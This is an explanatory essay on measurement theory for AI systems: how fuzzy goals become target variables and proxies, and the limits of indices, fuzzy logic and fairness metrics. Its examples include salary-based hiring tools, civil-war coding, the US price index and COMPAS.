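# Turning fuzzy human goals into measurable variables for AI systems, and the limits of measurement

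## How a goal becomes a variable

Computers work on variables, which are quantities or categories that take a definite value for each case, such as a salary, a test score, or whether a borrower missed a payment. The goals people bring to an artificial intelligence (AI) system seldom have that form. An employer wants good staff, and a hospital wants to find the patients who most need help. Neither goal has a unit of measurement, so somebody has to choose a variable to stand for it, and the system then works only with that variable. Social scientists met the same difficulty long ago with intelligence, democracy and social class. They call such an idea a construct, meaning something one wants to measure but cannot observe directly. Measurement theory is the study of how to get from a construct to numbers and how far to trust those numbers.

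A learning system needs such a variable because of how it learns. In supervised learning, which is common in software that helps make decisions about people, developers supply many past cases, each with a recorded answer. An algorithm computes an output for each case, compares it with the recorded answer and adjusts its internal settings to shrink the difference, so the answers must be in a form that a computer can compare. The variable that developers want to predict is called the target variable, and its recorded value for a case is that case's label. Reinforcement learning replaces recorded answers with a number called the reward, which the system receives after trying an action. The system then adjusts its settings to collect more reward in future. Without a label or a reward, the algorithm has no basis for adjusting its settings, and without some kind of score, nobody can test the finished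 system.

People can turn a goal into a variable almost without noticing that they have made a choice. In an example from *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a bank wants to lend to creditworthy people, so its data scientists build a model that predicts the probability of a missed payment. The gap between goal and variable is easier to see in hiring. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, that employers who want a program to find "good" candidates must first define "good" formally, and far more narrowly than in conversation. Usually several definitions are defensible, reasonable people disagree about them, and some may disadvantage legally protected groups more than others. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas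 (2019) imagine an employer who wants personable sales staff, finds no way to measure that, and settles for predicted sales figures because they are easier to monitor.

*Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (Jacobs, 2021) describes a hiring or promotion tool that measures employee quality by average salary over the last three years. Suppose the system learns from staff records. Employee quality is the construct, the three-year average is the target variable, and one person's average, say £41,200, is that person's label. The average is also a proxy, meaning an observable variable used in place of the construct of interest. Whether a variable is a proxy depends on the goal. If a firm trained a system on the same figures to forecast its wage bill, salary would not be a proxy. If the firm used reinforcement learning for promotions, the system might propose a candidate and receive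 that person's average salary as its reward. Either way, as Jacobs points out, the tool would encode quality as salary and so reinforce existing pay gaps between men and women and between racial groups.

### Four levels between the idea and the number

Using salary to measure quality involves several decisions. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, offer a framework that separates them. They wrote it for tests of generative AI, which produces content such as text or images, but they say it also suits other machine learning. The framework has four levels. The first is the background concept, which covers everything people mean by a word. The second is the systematised concept, which is one explicit, written meaning. The third is the measurement instruments, which are the procedures and materials used to produce values, such as a questionnaire, a scoring rule or a program that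 sorts text into classes. The fourth is the measurements themselves.

The background concept of a good employee includes many meanings, such as someone who sells a lot, someone who stays twenty years, or someone who quietly fixes other people's mistakes. Getting to the second level means deciding which of these meanings count. Suppose a firm hiring sales staff defines a good employee as someone who brings in lasting business and leaves no mess for others to clear up. It then has to choose observable variables, called indicators, to represent that definition. These might be yearly sales, the share of clients who renew, and the number of orders that a colleague had to correct. The firm also has to decide how to combine the indicators. If it uses a weighted sum, the weights determine how many lost clients one large sale offsets. No statistical method can settle that trade-off, because it is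 a judgement about what the firm values. The firm makes all these decisions before it looks at any data.

Operationalisation turns the written definition into a working procedure, which requires smaller decisions. The firm must decide whether cancelled orders count as sales, and how to treat someone who spent four months on parental leave, whose yearly total will be low for a reason unrelated to the definition. If the firm keeps no log of corrected orders, it may need to ask colleagues, which means choosing raters, writing guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and trying them out on a few cases. The firm then applies the procedure to a chosen group of people. This choice matters because results from current staff may not carry over to applicants. The resulting measurements, one number per employee, become the labels for a learning algorithm. Wallach and colleagues add a checking process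 called interrogation, for which they list separate tests of validity.

The salary tool in Jacobs's example goes straight from the first level to the third. According to Wallach and colleagues, people in machine learning often appear to do the same. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks (standard tests) of stereotyping in language models. Both define a stereotype in general terms, then go straight to instruments that rely on crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online. The definitions leave open whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, so the crowdworkers had to use their own understanding and could easily disagree. A firm has the same problem if it asks managers to rate staff for "quality" from 1 to 7 without specifying what quality means. One manager might rate sales and another loyalty, and the database would store both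 as "quality".

A related fault is that benchmarks of mathematical reasoning can start from different goals. MATH starts from problem-solving ability, while FrontierMath starts from what AI might contribute to mathematical research. Developers use both to assess "mathematical reasoning", but a system could do well on one and badly on the other without either result being wrong.

Skipping the second level also muddles arguments about a measure. Two people who disagree over salary as a measure of quality may have different ideas of a good employee, or they may share one idea and disagree about whether salary captures it. The first disagreement is about values, and staff and applicants have as much standing in it as engineers do, while the second is largely technical. Without a written definition, neither person can tell which disagreement they are having, and the engineers tend to win by default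 because only they understand how the measure works. Wallach and colleagues give the example of text that demeans social groups, where the systematised concept is a list of linguistic patterns, such as likening a group to animals. A disabled reader could object, without reading any code, that the list leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational".

### How data scientists choose in practice

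A few benchmarks cannot show how common the fault is, and field studies describe a messier process than the ideal of moving step by step from concept to number. Passi and Barocas draw on six months of fieldwork with the data science team of a large American company, which they give a pseudonym. One of its subsidiaries sold car dealers the details of people who wanted a car loan and had poor or limited credit histories. The trade calls these people leads, and the project manager wanted to improve lead quality.

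The business team agreed that a good lead was one whom a dealer could finance. Dealers differ, so a good lead became one whom a particular dealer was likely to finance. But few dealers shared their decisions with the company, so the team used credit scores instead, since market research suggested that a score above 500 made approval much more likely. Scores were available for only about a tenth of the leads, and only as ranges. By the end, the goal of finding better leads had become the task of sorting leads by whether their scores were above or below 500. For scores from 476 to 525, the best models did little better than chance, and the company halted the project.

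Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. Each link was a sensible response to a shortage of data, but the final measure didn't match the team's goal. The team had set out to learn which dealer would approve which person, while a score above 500 bears on whether dealers in general will approve a loan. Over time, the team came to treat the proxy as the problem to solve. When a business analyst later explained the failure, he talked about how hard it is to tell one kind of bad credit from another.

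For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare in late 2023 and found a similar habit of working upwards from the data. Bricolage is a French word for making do with what is available. The interviewees weighed validity against how well a model could predict the variable, whether the formulation was simple enough to explain and maintain, how much it cost, and whether the definition would still work in other schools or hospitals. They did not weigh these evenly. One used a fixed cut-off of 0.7 on a standard measure of predictive performance (guessing gets 0.5) to decide whether a project went ahead. There was no such cut-off for validity, and people tolerated flaws in it, especially when the stakes seemed low. Another interviewee suggested predicting whether university applicants would reach a grade average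 above 3.0, because other teams had used that figure for admissions.

The sample of fifteen people, drawn from the researchers' own professional networks, is too small and selective to support percentages. Anyone who recommends the four levels must still take the findings into account, because most teams cannot collect new data to fit a definition. Wallach and colleagues do allow teams to go back and revise the definition in light of cost and feasibility. The framework is probably most useful as a list of what a team needs to justify about a variable, regardless of the order in which it worked. A firm that starts from payroll data because that is what it has can still write down what it means by a good employee, then check how well the data match that definition.

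### Measurement models: height and social status

To compare a variable with a construct, one has to state how they connect. A measurement model does this: it is a set of stated assumptions, usually in statistical form, that link observed data to a construct. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, begin with height, where hardly anything can go wrong. Each reading from a ruler obeys the formula

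observed value = true value + error

Readings of the same height differ because the ruler may tilt or the person may misread it. Jacobs and Wallach assume that the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and a small spread. The errors then tend to cancel out over many readings, and the average approaches the true height. The typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. If one reading is typically off by 1 cm, the average of 25 is typically off by 0.2 cm.

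The formula causes few problems for height. People agree on what they are measuring once they have settled whether shoes and hair count and how to measure someone who uses a wheelchair. A person's height exists whether or not anyone measures it, and a ruler's errors go in both directions and don't depend on who is being measured. Self-reported height is less reliable. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites which found that men and women both overstate their height, men more often and by more. Because these errors tend to go in one direction and vary with gender, averaging more reports would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

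Socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others, cannot be measured directly. The simplest method uses income as a proxy, which requires two assumptions. The first is that status (*s*) equals income (*i*). The second is that the income on file equals *i*, without error. Together, these assumptions equate the income on file with the person's status.

The assumption about records can fail by itself. Jacobs and Wallach recount a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, a British benefits system that totalled claimants' wages over a rolling month starting when they submitted their claim. If someone received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall within one such month. The system then took the monthly wage to be £2,000 and calculated the benefit from that figure. The error was in measuring income, and better bookkeeping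 would fix it.

Careful record-keeping cannot correct a wrong assumption about how income relates to status. Applying the form that suited height gives recorded income = status + error, which makes much stronger assumptions. Each person must have one true amount of status, on the same scale as income, and everything else that affects income must be noise that averages out and is unrelated to who the person is. An artist with a large fortune and a small income does not fit this model, nor does a student from a rich family. Averaging a hundred of the artist's payslips would estimate her income more precisely, but would not reduce the gap between her income and her status. That gap cannot be subtracted either, because no second instrument gives the true value of status. (An operationalist, who holds that a concept means no more than the operations that measure it, would deny that the gap exists.)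 Adding wealth, education and occupation should help, but requires new assumptions about how to combine them.

The same test applies to the salary tool. Its makers in effect assume that salary = quality + error. This makes the gender pay gap part of the error, so the usual assumption about errors requires the gap to be unrelated to gender.

### What arithmetic the numbers allow

Once numbers are recorded, people tend to calculate with them, and some of those calculations are meaningless. In 1946 the psychophysicist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales into four types, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Measurement in Science*. The types differ in how much the numbers can be changed without losing information about the things measured.

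| Scale | Example | Changes that lose no information | Arithmetic it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Department codes (1 for sales, 2 for accounts) | Swapping codes one for one | Counting the cases in each class |
| Ordinal | A manager's rating from 1 to 7 | Any change that keeps the order | Ranking and medians as well |
| Interval | Temperature in degrees Celsius | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Subtraction and averages as well |
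| Ratio | Salary in pounds | Multiplying by a positive number | Ratios as well, such as "twice as much" |

An object at 60°C is not twice as hot as one at 30°C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. Ratings carry even less information, because the step from 5 to 6 may not equal the step from 6 to 7. Suppose two managers give Anna 4 and 4, and give Ben 2 and 7. Ben has the higher average, 4.5 against 4. Relabelling 4 as 6, and the old 5 and 6 as values between 6 and 7, preserves the order of the grades, which is all an ordinal scale records. But Anna's average is now 6, while Ben's is still 4.5. Ranking staff by average rating therefore assumes roughly equal steps, which may be true of a given form but needs to be justified.

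A proxy can also make a construct seem to have a scale that it lacks. Salary is on a ratio scale, so £60,000 is twice £30,000, but the person earning £60,000 is not necessarily twice as good at the job. Jacobs and Wallach mention that someone who measures status by income could just as well assume *i* = 4*s*² as *s* = *i*. Under the first equation, a person with four times the income has only twice the status. Both models rank people in the same order but give different ratios of status, and there is no way to tell from income data alone which is right. Without an independent reason to believe in a particular link between salary and quality, salary shows at most how employees rank in quality, and only if better employees always earn more.

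### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable to the extent that repeated or parallel measurements agree, and valid to the extent that it captures the intended construct for a given use. Jacobs and Wallach compare reliability to precision in statistics and validity to freedom from bias. If a man's measured height changes by several inches from one day to the next, the measure is unreliable, perhaps because he sometimes keeps his shoes on. The three-year average salary is reliable, since two clerks with the same payroll records will reach the same figure and next month's average will hardly differ. But it can be quite invalid as a measure of employee quality, because pay also depends on bargaining, on what the last employer could afford, and on the pay gaps already mentioned. Validity comes in degrees and depends on the use, so the same figure would serve a mortgage lender well in judging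 what repayments someone can manage.

Good test results don't establish that a measure is valid. Developers normally hold back some labelled cases and report how often the finished model predicts them correctly. But as Passi and Barocas observe, the held-back labels usually come from the same process as the training labels, so the result shows how well the model predicts the label. If that process recorded the outcome wrongly, the training and test data share the mistake, and it won't show up in the test results. Even if a salary tool came within a few pounds on every held-back record, that would show only that it predicts pay well.

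## Concepts without sharp boundaries or a single dimension

A firm that tries to define a good employee may find that one variable can't capture the definition. A discrete variable takes one of a fixed set of values, such as yes and no or the grades 1 to 7, so it needs a rule that assigns each case exactly one value. Some concepts have no sharp boundary for the rule to follow, some cover cases that share no single property, and some have several dimensions with no agreed way to weigh them against each other. Many of the goals people set for AI systems have all three problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

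### One problem at a time

"Tall" has no sharp boundary, a feature that philosophers call vagueness. A man of 150 cm is not tall and a man of 200 cm is, but no particular millimetre separates the tall from the rest. More precise measurement would not help, because one can know a man's height exactly and still be unsure whether he is tall. The concept is otherwise simple, since all tall people share the property of considerable height, and height is a single dimension, so anyone can tell which of two people is taller.

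Suppose a clinic diagnoses a disorder whenever a patient has at least two of four symptoms, each recorded as present or absent. One patient has insomnia and headaches, and another has nausea and a rash. Both have the disorder but share no symptom, even though the rule sets a sharp boundary and gives every symptom equal weight. They do share the property of having at least two symptoms on the list, but this only restates the rule and gives no reason to expect that their illnesses have the same cause or respond to the same drug.

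Many psychiatric diagnoses have this form. *A Theory of Measurement* (Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller, 2016) discusses the manual that most North American clinicians use to diagnose mental disorders. Its checklists supposedly help clinicians agree, but are less helpful in research, presumably because people with the same diagnosis can have quite different things wrong with them.

An Olympic medal table shows the problem with ranking things on several dimensions. Leaving out bronze, suppose one country wins ten golds and five silvers, and another wins eight golds and twenty silvers. The counts are exact and both countries are judged on the same kinds of medal, but which did better depends on how many silvers a gold is worth. The first country did better only if a gold is worth more than seven and a half silvers. People who rank countries by golds and people who rank them by total medals have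 never agreed on a rate.

"Good work" as a goal for an AI system has all these difficulties. No sharp line separates good work from adequate work, a good poem has little in common with a good tax return, and a writer often has to give up some clarity to gain accuracy.

### Neurath's congested concepts

Otto Neurath, a sociologist and philosopher who helped found the Vienna Circle, thought that most everyday concepts were like this. He called them *Ballungen*, from the German word for a congested urban area with ill-defined edges. In *Measurement*, Cartwright and Runhardt (2014) use the term Ballung concept for a concept whose instances resemble one another like members of a family, who may look alike without all sharing any one visible feature. Ballung concepts usually also have blurred edges and several dimensions, so the clinic's checklist is unusually tidy.

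Bradburn and colleagues contrast Ballung concepts with pinpoint concepts, which pick out one specific feature. Mortality rate is a pinpoint concept, while health, disease and poverty tend to be Ballung concepts. A concept can be precise even if people invented the category, as with "stepmother", which depends entirely on social arrangements. A loosely defined concept can also become precise, as temperature did when scientists improved their definitions, instruments and theories together. A team that struggles to define its goal therefore can't immediately conclude that no precise definition exists.

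The sociologist Max Weber, who influenced Neurath, doubted that social scientists could often repeat what physicists had done. Physicists can replace a concept that does not fit into exact laws. Social scientists have less freedom to do this, because people want to know about poverty, not a neater substitute. AI developers are in much the same position when a customer asks for helpful answers.

### Three requirements that must fit together

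Cartwright and Runhardt say that a measurement needs a characterisation, which defines the quantity or category; a representation, which gives its values a form such as yes/no, a number or a table; and procedures for finding the value in a particular case. Characterisation roughly matches the systematised concept in the framework of Wallach and colleagues, and procedures match the measurement instruments. Listing representation separately is useful because a team can define a concept carefully and still record it in an unsuitable form.

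Suppose researchers characterise poverty as living on less than $2 a day. A yes/no variable suits that definition, and a census or sample survey could supply the values. If they decide that poverty also involves access to clean water, electricity, education and housing, a yes/no variable no longer captures the concept, and the survey needs more questions. The procedures can also fail to match the representation. Bradburn and colleagues point out that counting the obese people in a population works if obesity is a yes/no variable, but does not measure how obese anyone is.

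Trouble with a procedure can also expose a gap in the characterisation. Cartwright and Runhardt imagine researchers who all define a civil war as a conflict with more than 1,000 deaths a year and record it as yes or no, but who disagree about whether Syria qualifies. Some of them count only dead combatants, while others include civilians. The definition doesn't specify whose deaths to count, so they have to revise it.

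A very abstract characterisation can make this fit hard to achieve. The economist Amartya Sen characterises well-being as the freedom to choose among many lives that one has reason to value. Cartwright and Runhardt think this may come much closer to what people mean than income or life expectancy does. But Sen's characterisation contains too little information to settle on a measurement procedure, and two reasonable procedures might give very different results. The United Nations' Human Development Index combines life expectancy, education and national income, so statisticians know fairly well what to collect, but the three together are probably not what anyone means by well-being.

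### Counting civil wars

Research on civil war shows how much can depend on these choices. *What Is Civil War?* (Sambanis, 2004) begins from a standard definition of civil war as military action inside a country in which the national government takes an active part, both sides resist effectively, and the death toll exceeds some threshold, typically 1,000. The definition includes a threshold because organised violence ranges continuously in scale, with no natural point at which it becomes a war.

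Some researchers apply the threshold of 1,000 deaths to a single year, and others apply it to the whole conflict. Sambanis describes a conflict that kills 600 people in its first year, almost nobody for three years, and then another 600. Under the cumulative rule this might be a civil war, while a data set with an annual rule would record two episodes of lesser violence. The cumulative rule could also classify a terrorist campaign that kills 25 people a year as a civil war after forty years. One pair of researchers tried to prevent this by also requiring an average of 100 deaths a year. Their rules would exclude a conflict with 900 deaths over nine years and include one with 1,000 deaths over ten, although both were equally intense.

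An annual death threshold also produces odd results. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl (2019), in *Sovereignty Rupture as a Central Concept in Quantitative Measures of Civil War*, discuss a widely used data set that lists some form of conflict in Colombia from 1964 through 2013. Only ten of those years reach 1,000 deaths, and they are scattered between 1985 and 2005. A researcher could count this as one long war or several short ones, and the choice changes the estimate of how often civil wars start. Other studies use a threshold of 25 battle deaths a year, which puts minor clashes in the same category as the Syrian war, with its more than 400,000 dead.

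These differences affect some of the findings. Sambanis ran the same statistical model on twelve versions of the data and found that some conclusions changed with the coding rules while others were remarkably robust. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl recoded the wars, defining civil war as a break in a state's sovereignty, then repeated several earlier studies. The earlier results often weakened or disappeared. This shows that they depended partly on how civil war was defined. It doesn't prove the original studies wrong, since the new coding also rests on a choice of concept.

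For example, case studies and a large literature suggest that ethnically diverse countries are more prone to conflict. But Cartwright and Runhardt report that when researchers looked for a correlation between diversity and civil war, they found a small one under some values of the thresholds and none under others. One explanation is that the category of civil war includes wars with different causes, so averaging over all of them hides the effect. Sambanis had therefore defined a narrower category of ethnic civil war, fought between ethnic communities over their power in relation to the state. Statistical studies using that category did find that diversity raises the risk.

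If this explanation is right, moving the death threshold could not have solved the problem, because the category mixed different kinds of war. However, some of the link between diversity and ethnic war follows from the definition alone, since a country with only one ethnic group cannot have a war between ethnic groups. Researchers who narrow a category after a disappointing result may also be searching for a definition that gives them the result they expected. Testing the narrower category on conflicts that were not used to choose it would help rule this out.

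### Who loses when a price index changes

The definition of inflation can directly affect people's incomes, because US social security and veterans' benefits rise with the Consumer Price Index. The index measures inflation by comparing the price of a fixed basket of consumer goods from one year to the next. According to a Senate Finance Committee document, the fixed basket is a strength because the idea is simple, but also a weakness because the basket becomes less representative as shoppers buy less of what has become expensive or move to cheaper shops.

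The Committee appointed five economists, known as the Boskin Commission, to study the problem. Their report, *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996), recommended adjusting the index down by 1.1 percentage points a year. The Commission could only advise, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics produces the index. According to *Consumer Price Index* (2000), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the Bureau made seven changes to its methods between December 1996 and June 1999. GAO's summary says the Commission argued, in part, that the index relied on a fixed set of outlets and so missed the savings people make by switching to cheaper ones.

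Cartwright and Runhardt point out that many elderly people and poor veterans cannot easily switch to discount stores, which are often far from town centres. If the index reflects discount prices, these people's benefits fall behind the prices they pay.

Some invented figures show how large the effect could be. Take a benefit of $1,000 a month and an index that rises by 3% a year. After ten years the benefit is $1,344. With 1.1 points taken off each year's increase, it is $1,207. Someone whose own costs have risen by only 1.9% a year, thanks to discount stores and other substitutions, is no worse off than before. Someone whose costs have risen by the full 3% is short by $137 a month. (The 1.1 points covered several supposed faults, so the change to outlets alone would cost less.)

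The lower figure might accurately measure the average consumer's cost of living but still be a poor measure of a housebound pensioner's. Better price data would not fix this, because the two figures measure different things. The government could calculate a separate index for people on benefits by finding out where they shop and what they buy, but it would then have to decide which other groups deserve their own. An average satisfaction score for a chatbot has the same problem if a minority of users use it differently from the rest.

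### Weights and a pass mark

When a concept has several dimensions, the usual way to get a single number is to score each dimension and take a weighted average. For example, a developer might score two replies from a language model for correctness, clarity and brevity, each out of 10, and accept any reply with a weighted average of at least 7.

| Reply | Correctness | Clarity | Brevity | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Equal weights |
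|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 5 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6.6 | 7.0 |

With the first set of weights, A scores 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.2 and passes, while B fails. Equal weights reverse both results, even though the replies and their scores stay the same. The weights act as exchange rates between the criteria. Under the first set, one point of correctness is worth three points of clarity, and under equal weights it is worth one.

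Suppose the weight not given to correctness is always split equally between clarity and brevity. Then A beats B only if correctness has more than half of the total weight. B reaches the pass mark only if correctness has a third of the weight or less, and A reaches it only if correctness has at least five ninths. For any weight in between, the developer would reject both replies.

The method of combining the scores matters too. The Human Development Index uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the components and takes a root. This penalises uneven scores. With equal weights, B's geometric mean is the cube root of 6 × 8 × 7, or about 6.95, so B now fails as well.

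Some comparisons need no weights. A third reply with scores of 9, 8 and 7 is at least as good as A and B on every count, so it ranks above both under any positive weights. This is a partial order, which ranks some pairs but leaves others, such as A and B, unranked. Bradburn and colleagues say that a country that does better on every health indicator has a healthier population, but that among a large group of European countries with mixed results, there is no fact about which is healthiest. They attribute this to the concept of public health, not to a fault in the measure, though whether it reflects a limit in the world is a further question.

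Poorly chosen weights can defeat the purpose of a measure. Bradburn and colleagues cite a criticism of the Hamilton scale, a 17-question measure of depression severity. The scale allows up to four points for suicidal behaviour, six for insomnia and four for fidgeting. On these questions, a patient who has attempted suicide might score the same as one who is somewhat fidgety and sleeps a little badly, and a drug could improve scores simply by sedating people. Bradburn and colleagues also describe a diabetes trial in which strict control of blood sugar reduced a combined measure of bad outcomes by 12%. The measure included deaths, heart attacks and strokes, but most of the improvement came from fewer referrals for laser treatment of the retina, and the number of patients who lost vision did not change significantly.

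Even weights based on expert opinion may not produce a good measure of a concept. Cartwright and Bradburn, in *A Theory of Measurement*, an earlier paper with the same title, describe how the US National Research Council tried to measure the quality of PhD programmes. The Council surveyed academics about twenty objective characteristics of a good programme and used their answers to set the weights. Many of the resulting ratings clashed with widely held views about which programmes were good, so the Council added a second measure that took reputation into account. Cartwright and Bradburn argue that such a weighted average often creates a new, more manageable concept instead of measuring the original one. The new concept can be worthwhile if it helps to predict or explain something, but somebody has to show that it does. People who see a ranking of "quality" will also probably assume that it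 refers to the original concept.

### What each representation keeps and drops

Each way of recording a concept preserves only some of the information. Fuzzy membership, the last entry in the table, is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how fully a case belongs to a category.

| Representation | Keeps | Drops | Somebody must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | A definite answer for each case | Distance from the boundary, and all differences between cases on the same side | The cut-off |
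| Degrees on one scale | The order of cases, and the size of differences if the steps are equal | Every aspect that the scale leaves out | The dimension |
| Table of indicators | Each aspect separately | A ranking of most mixed cases | The indicators |
| Weighted index | A complete ranking | Which aspects produced the score | The indicators, the weights and the formula |
| Fuzzy membership | A gradual boundary | The reasons for a middling value | The membership function |

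A yes/no measure of civil war records a 1 for years at the start and near the end of a conflict, even if the fighting has changed completely. A graded scale keeps some of that detail but can miss whole aspects of a concept. Income per head measures poverty on a scale with a true zero, yet Cartwright and Runhardt note that Sri Lanka, Costa Rica and the Indian state of Kerala have at times had much higher life expectancy than expected from their incomes. A common explanation is that they provided schools, clean water and health care that individuals could not have bought for themselves.

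The European Union measures social exclusion with a table of indicators. A few leading indicators apply to every member state, a longer list adds detail, and each country can add indicators that matter locally, such as the waiting list for state rental housing in Finland. The table describes exclusion more fully than any single number, but it seldom shows whether one country has more exclusion than another.

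Cartwright and Runhardt conclude that the best representation depends on its purpose. A table suits someone who wants to know what poverty is like in a country, while someone who must produce a ranking needs an index. Using many measures side by side also has drawbacks. Collecting the data is expensive, studies become hard to compare, and people can choose to report only the measures that make them look good.

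AI developers can keep separate scores for correctness, clarity and brevity in their own reports, where they can see that reply A needs clearer writing. But reinforcement learning usually needs a single reward for each action, so for training they have to choose how to weight the three scores, even if they would rather not rank the replies.

### Whether fuzzy logic solves the problem

Engineers sometimes answer that computers can handle vague concepts. In 1965 Lotfi Zadeh published a theory of fuzzy sets, in which a case can belong to a set to any degree between 0 and 1. A membership function assigns the degree. For "tall", it might assign 0 up to 170 cm, 1 from 190 cm, and steadily rising values in between, so a man of 180 cm is tall to degree 0.5. This means that "tall" half applies to him. It is not a 50% chance that he is tall, because his height is known.

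For a concept like this, whose only problem is vagueness, fuzzy membership is a clear improvement on a yes/no classification. Two men who differ by a millimetre get almost the same value, which matches how people use the word. But somebody had to pick 170 and 190 cm as the endpoints. If the rise ran from 175 to 185 cm instead, a man of 176 cm would be tall to degree 0.1 rather than 0.3, and measuring him again would not show which value is right. A survey could narrow the options, though the answer would depend on the people surveyed. An airline that wanted to offer extra legroom to tall passengers would still need a cut-off, such as a membership of 0.6.

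Fuzzy logic helps less with concepts that have several dimensions, because the developer must choose among several rules for combining them. Suppose a good reply is one that is correct, clear and brief, and the developer divides the earlier scores by 10 to get degrees of membership. Gödel logic takes the lowest value, which gives 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. Product logic multiplies the values, which gives 0.18 and about 0.34. Łukasiewicz logic adds two values, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with 0, then does the same with that result and the third value, which gives 0 and 0.1. B scores higher under all three rules, but only because they treat the three qualities alike. A developer who thinks correctness matters most would have to add that priority, which raises the question of weights again.

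Krasanakis and Papadopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating AI Group Fairness*, apply fuzzy logic to fairness between groups and state the choices this requires: the type of logic, the degree to which the system's results differ between groups (*e*), and the degree of group membership (*s*). They describe *s* as the extent to which one encounters members of the group. They hope to base these choices on input from the people concerned, for example through questionnaires.

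They criticise the common practice of tolerating a difference of up to 20% between groups. The figure comes from guidelines on how often men and women receive a favourable decision, and developers have applied it to other kinds of error and other groups without justification. In Łukasiewicz logic, the strictest version of bias in the framework equals *e* + *s* − 1, or 0 if that is negative. If *s* is 0.8, any difference up to 0.2 counts as no bias at all. If *s* is 0.9, the tolerance falls to 0.1. This is better than copying a threshold from elsewhere because people can discuss what it means, but they still have to choose *s*.

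The choice of logic can bring back the sharp boundary. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos define fairness as the negation of bias, and in Gödel and product logic the negation of any value above 0 is 0. A system with the slightest bias then has a fairness of 0, as it would under a yes/no definition. They suggest choosing the logic by asking people how far a statement weakens as more uncertain claims are added to it, but leave rigorous collection of the answers to future work. Even a well-run questionnaire would produce an average, which may not match what any respondent had in mind if respondents mean different things by fairness.

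## Fairness and its incompatible measures

People may go on meaning different things by fairness even after hearing each other out. Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that some disagreements of this sort are reasonable even though they never end. In one of his examples, two people argue over whether a painting is in oils or in tempera. They agree on what the words mean, so examining the paint could settle the matter. It wouldn't settle an argument over whether the painting is a work of art, because the two people probably disagree about what art is.

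Gallie calls a concept essentially contested if using it properly inevitably involves endless disputes about its proper use. No argument can resolve these disputes, but each side has respectable arguments and evidence. He illustrates this with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. Every team bowls at the same objects, but one team concentrates on speed, another on direction, and others on height, swerve or spin. There are no points or judges. The champions are whichever team plays best, and each team's supporters think theirs does. They can't settle this by keeping score because they disagree about what should earn points.

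Gallie sets seven conditions. The concept must express approval of an achievement that has several parts, people must be able to rank those parts differently without absurdity, and new circumstances must be able to change what counts as a good instance. Each side must also know that others use the concept differently and have some grasp of their criteria. But people could meet these first five conditions and simply be confused, using one word for two unrelated things. Gallie therefore adds that all parties must accept the authority of the same original example, as many democratic movements look back to the French Revolution, and that their rivalry must plausibly help to develop what was good in it. He admits that it is usually very hard to tell whether it does.

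"Civil war" has several dimensions too, but calling a conflict a civil war does not commend it, so researchers can adopt a definition for one study without taking a moral position. "Social justice", one of Gallie's own examples, does commend what it describes, and he finds two rival descriptions of it. Under one, a just society gives people what they merit. Under the other, people cooperate to produce what a worthwhile life requires, and everyone who cooperates gets enough to live one. He thinks any morality worth the name contains both, just as parents encourage a child to show her worth one day and to pitch in for the family the next.

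Jacobs and Wallach call fairness "essentially contested", but they use the term more loosely than Gallie, to mean that fairness has several meanings, which depend on context and sometimes conflict. It is unclear whether fairness would pass all seven of Gallie's tests, since it has no obvious original example, as democracy has in the French Revolution. Even if it doesn't, the conflicting meanings cause trouble for measurement, because an engineer who picks a formula for fairness also picks a meaning, and someone who holds another meaning can reject the formula without making a mistake.

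### Three measures of group fairness

The best-known dispute over such formulas concerns COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants in the United States from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was equally accurate for both groups. The two claims used different measures, and the data supported both.

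Each measure below compares two groups, A and B. Let *Y* be 1 if a person reoffends and 0 if not, let *F* be 1 if the system flags that person as high-risk and 0 if not, and let *G* be the person's group. The expression P(*F* = 1 | *G* = A) means the probability that the system flags a person, given that the person belongs to group A.

**Equal selection rates**, also known as statistical or demographic parity, require the system to flag the same share of each group:

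P(*F* = 1 | *G* = A) = P(*F* = 1 | *G* = B)

**Equal error rates**, also known as error rate balance or equalised odds, involve two comparisons. The false-positive rate is the share of people who don't reoffend whom the system flags anyway. The false-negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom it misses. Both must be the same in each group:

P(*F* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = A) = P(*F* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = B)

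P(*F* = 0 | *Y* = 1, *G* = A) = P(*F* = 0 | *Y* = 1, *G* = B)

**Equal predictive value**, or predictive parity, requires that flagged people go on to reoffend equally often in each group:

P(*Y* = 1 | *F* = 1, *G* = A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *F* = 1, *G* = B)

ProPublica compared error rates, while Northpointe compared predictive values. As Jacobs and Wallach explain, equal predictive value means that a score has the same meaning for defendants in either group, and equal error rates mean that the two groups experience comparable errors. A judge who reads the score has reason to want equal predictive value, but a defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about how likely the system is to flag her.

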